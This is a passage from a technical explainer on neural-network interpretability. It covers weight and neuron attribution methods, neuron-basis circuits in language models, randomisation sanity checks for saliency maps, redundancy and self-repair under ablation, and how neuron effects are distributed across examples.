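They applied the method to the Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on the same stories, and Pythia 70M, an ordinary dense model. They then checked the best descriptions on text that had played no part in writing them. The paper's summary says that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers have one short description that identifies when they matter. The detailed results include a higher and a lower set of figures, which depend on how strict the check is:

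| Model | Pass one check on new text | Pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop version, gives the figures from the single check. To pass the strict test, a weight must score above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight reliably, rather than by luck on one sample. When the researchers rescored the weights on ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia.

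The two story models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and training text. Under the strict test, the sparse model's rate was about six times higher than the other's. But the percentages count only nonzero weights, and they depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Using a different language model for the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four models' ranking stayed the same.

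A weight's score also depends on what its description can refer to. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored -0.98, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. When they could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some weights that fail the test may therefore have simple roles that these descriptions can't express.

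Studying single weights can also refine a neuron's label. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects:

| Weights | What they respond to |
|---|---|
| 6 | Speech verbs, which raise the neuron's activation |
| 3 | Mostly mental verbs such as "thought" and "believed", which lower it |
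| 1 | "would" and "could", which lower it |
| 7 | Commas and full stops |
| 3 | Other specific words or phrases |

The neuron therefore separates speech verbs from similar verbs that might otherwise activate it. However, not every label in the table passed the test. The description for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of the weight's effect, but the researchers kept it because it fits the neighbouring weights. They also point out that the study identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes.

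### Multiplying activations by gradients

A gradient is much cheaper than ablating every component separately. One backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back to the input, gives the rate at which the output $y$ changes with every activation in the model. Multiplying an activation $x_i$ by its gradient estimates how much it contributes relative to zero:

$$\text{attribution}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

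For a linear neuron, the output is $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$ and the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is simply $w_i$, so

$$\text{attribution}_i = w_ix_i.$$

In a linear unit, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is the weight on that input, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives the weight-input product. Activation-times-gradient attribution extends this product to a whole network by using the gradient in place of a single weight.

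The extension can fail where the network is nonlinear. For example, the earlier ReLU neuron with products 0.18, -0.5 and 0.3 has a pre-activation of -0.02. Its gradient is zero, so all three inputs get an attribution of zero, although removing the second would raise the output from 0 to 0.48.

Attribution can also be zero for an input that determines the output. This happens in the earlier two-neuron network with an Olden score of zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. At $x = 2$, the slope is zero and so is the attribution, but setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope along the path from zero to the actual input. The average slope is 1, so the attribution is 2, which matches the effect of the ablation. However, the method needs several backward passes.

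### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP, a form of activation-times-gradient attribution, to challenge the assumption that neurons are too entangled to make good units for a circuit. Many researchers had held this assumption and trained sparse autoencoders or transcoders to replace neurons.

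RelP treats the model as nearly linear around one example by fixing the normalisation divisors, the attention patterns and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ inside Swish at their values on that example. Gated neurons still multiply two inputs, so activation times gradient would count their activation twice. With a gate input of 3 and a linear input of 2, for example, the activation is 5.7, and each input is credited with 5.7. RelP halves both credits so that they sum to 5.7.

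RelP takes account of later layers, but it would miss two roles because it freezes parts of the computation. With the final divisor fixed, a last-layer neuron's RelP score equals its direct logit attribution, so an entropy neuron would score close to zero. A neuron that only switches attention heads off would also score zero, because the attention patterns are fixed.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest of the four kinds of sentence, the model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two versions times the gradient, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then measured the gap between the logits of the two verb forms:

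$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{gap with only the circuit} - \text{gap with everything ablated}}{\text{gap in the full model} - \text{gap with everything ablated}}.$$

The researchers ablated neurons by setting them to their average values. They first scored the circuit with all other neurons ablated, a test on which a perfect circuit scores 1. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit and kept the rest, which should give a score of 0.

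About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and that 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token position. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, which earlier comparisons had used as the neuron baseline. Those outputs are written in the residual stream's coordinates, which have no special meaning, so the earlier comparisons understated how well neurons work as units for circuits.

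With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The difference disappeared with RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also reproduce the model exactly, whereas autoencoders leave an error. A learned replacement can change the mechanism it is supposed to explain. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour.

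Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a small circuit isn't necessarily interpretable, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

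In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This confirms a role for that neuron, but the 23 hand-picked neurons are weak evidence about the other 234. The descriptions came from the texts that activate each neuron, so testing a neuron's role required intervening. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by intervening. On most tasks, the neurons that the descriptions picked out affected the model's behaviour no more than random neurons did.

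### Random weights as a control

A score meant to explain what a model has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels in an image. They randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

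Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. With input times gradient, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the maps kept the outline of the object, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar.

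An example with four pixels and a linear neuron shows how this happens:

| Pixel | Value | Trained weight | Product | Random weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | -0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | -0.8 | -0.72 |
| 4 | 1 | -0.3 | -0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By absolute size, both sets of products rank pixel 3 first, pixel 4 second and the dark pixels last. The zeros in the image determine most of this ranking, whatever the weights are. When many inputs are zero, a map of the absolute sizes of weight-input products can therefore mostly show which inputs are nonzero, and the information about the model is in the signs.

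Adebayo and colleagues also retrained models on randomly shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise. Input-times-gradient maps from these models still showed the handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for real explanations. Khaitan and Banerjee apply the same kind of control to weight-input products by comparing trained, untrained and shuffled-label networks.

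Later work showed that the test ranks methods poorly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise score extremely well on one of its main similarity measures, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also found that randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left the network's outputs strongly correlated with the originals, because some connections bypass that layer. A correct explanation should therefore stay similar too. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test, beat plain gradients at predicting how covering parts of an image affects the output.

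The results of randomization tests also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. Passing a randomization test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing one can have more than one cause. But a score that stays the same when every weight is random can't reveal what training put into those weights.

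The control is also useful for testing descriptions written by language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A good description of when a feature is active therefore doesn't establish that the model learned the feature or uses it.

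### Neurons that cover for each other

Ablation can miss a whole group of neurons when they are redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons involved in predicting "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated the other neurons in the same six layers, except some that are always active, and tested all 64 subsets of the group. Removing any one of the six left the predictions close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.07. In a group that copies text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would identify that copying neuron but probably miss all six "an" neurons.

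A behaviour may also have more than one correct circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons in models from three families and finds that different subsets can be sufficient for the same behaviour. It also reports that two kinds of ablation, setting activations to zero and replacing them with values from other examples, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

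Other components can also react to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy. Part of it came from a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components write, and the set varied from prompt to prompt.

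*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a full deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on after the damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a logit. In one model, a later component always subtracts half of whatever the neuron adds. In another, a backup does nothing until the neuron's contribution falls to 2, and then holds the logit at 2:

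| Neuron's contribution | Logit with the opposing component | Logit with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the neuron lowers the logit by 2 in both models. Halving its contribution lowers the logit by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second. Researchers can therefore tell the models apart by reducing the activation in steps, but not by a single ablation.

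### Which examples the average includes

A neuron that matters a great deal on a few tokens can have almost no effect on average. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons in a model that has 250,880 and measured the loss on the model's written reasoning. Ablating a single neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, about a quarter of the change produced by disturbances the size of rounding errors. Neuron rankings from two separate halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059.

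Such a ranking is mostly noise. Weights have the advantage of being free of this kind of sampling error, although an exact weight can still be misleading. Despite this result, single neurons can matter. The copying neuron had a large effect on prompts that required copying, which an average over mixed text could have hidden.

Researchers often avoid this problem by studying only the examples that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those examples account for. They set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn, treating a channel as a neuron, and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss on every validation image. They then added up the absolute effects, starting with the images that activated the neuron most:

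| Images included | Share of total effect, all layers | Share of total effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2% by activation has about 7.6 times the average effect, but there are so few of these images that a label based on them leaves nearly all of the neuron's effect unexplained. For example, neuron 136 in the last group responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label based only on its top images would leave out the animals.

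Setting a neuron's activations to zero also removes any constant part of them, which can change the output on every image. This may make the effects look more evenly spread than they are. Replacing activations with their averages could give a different distribution of effects.
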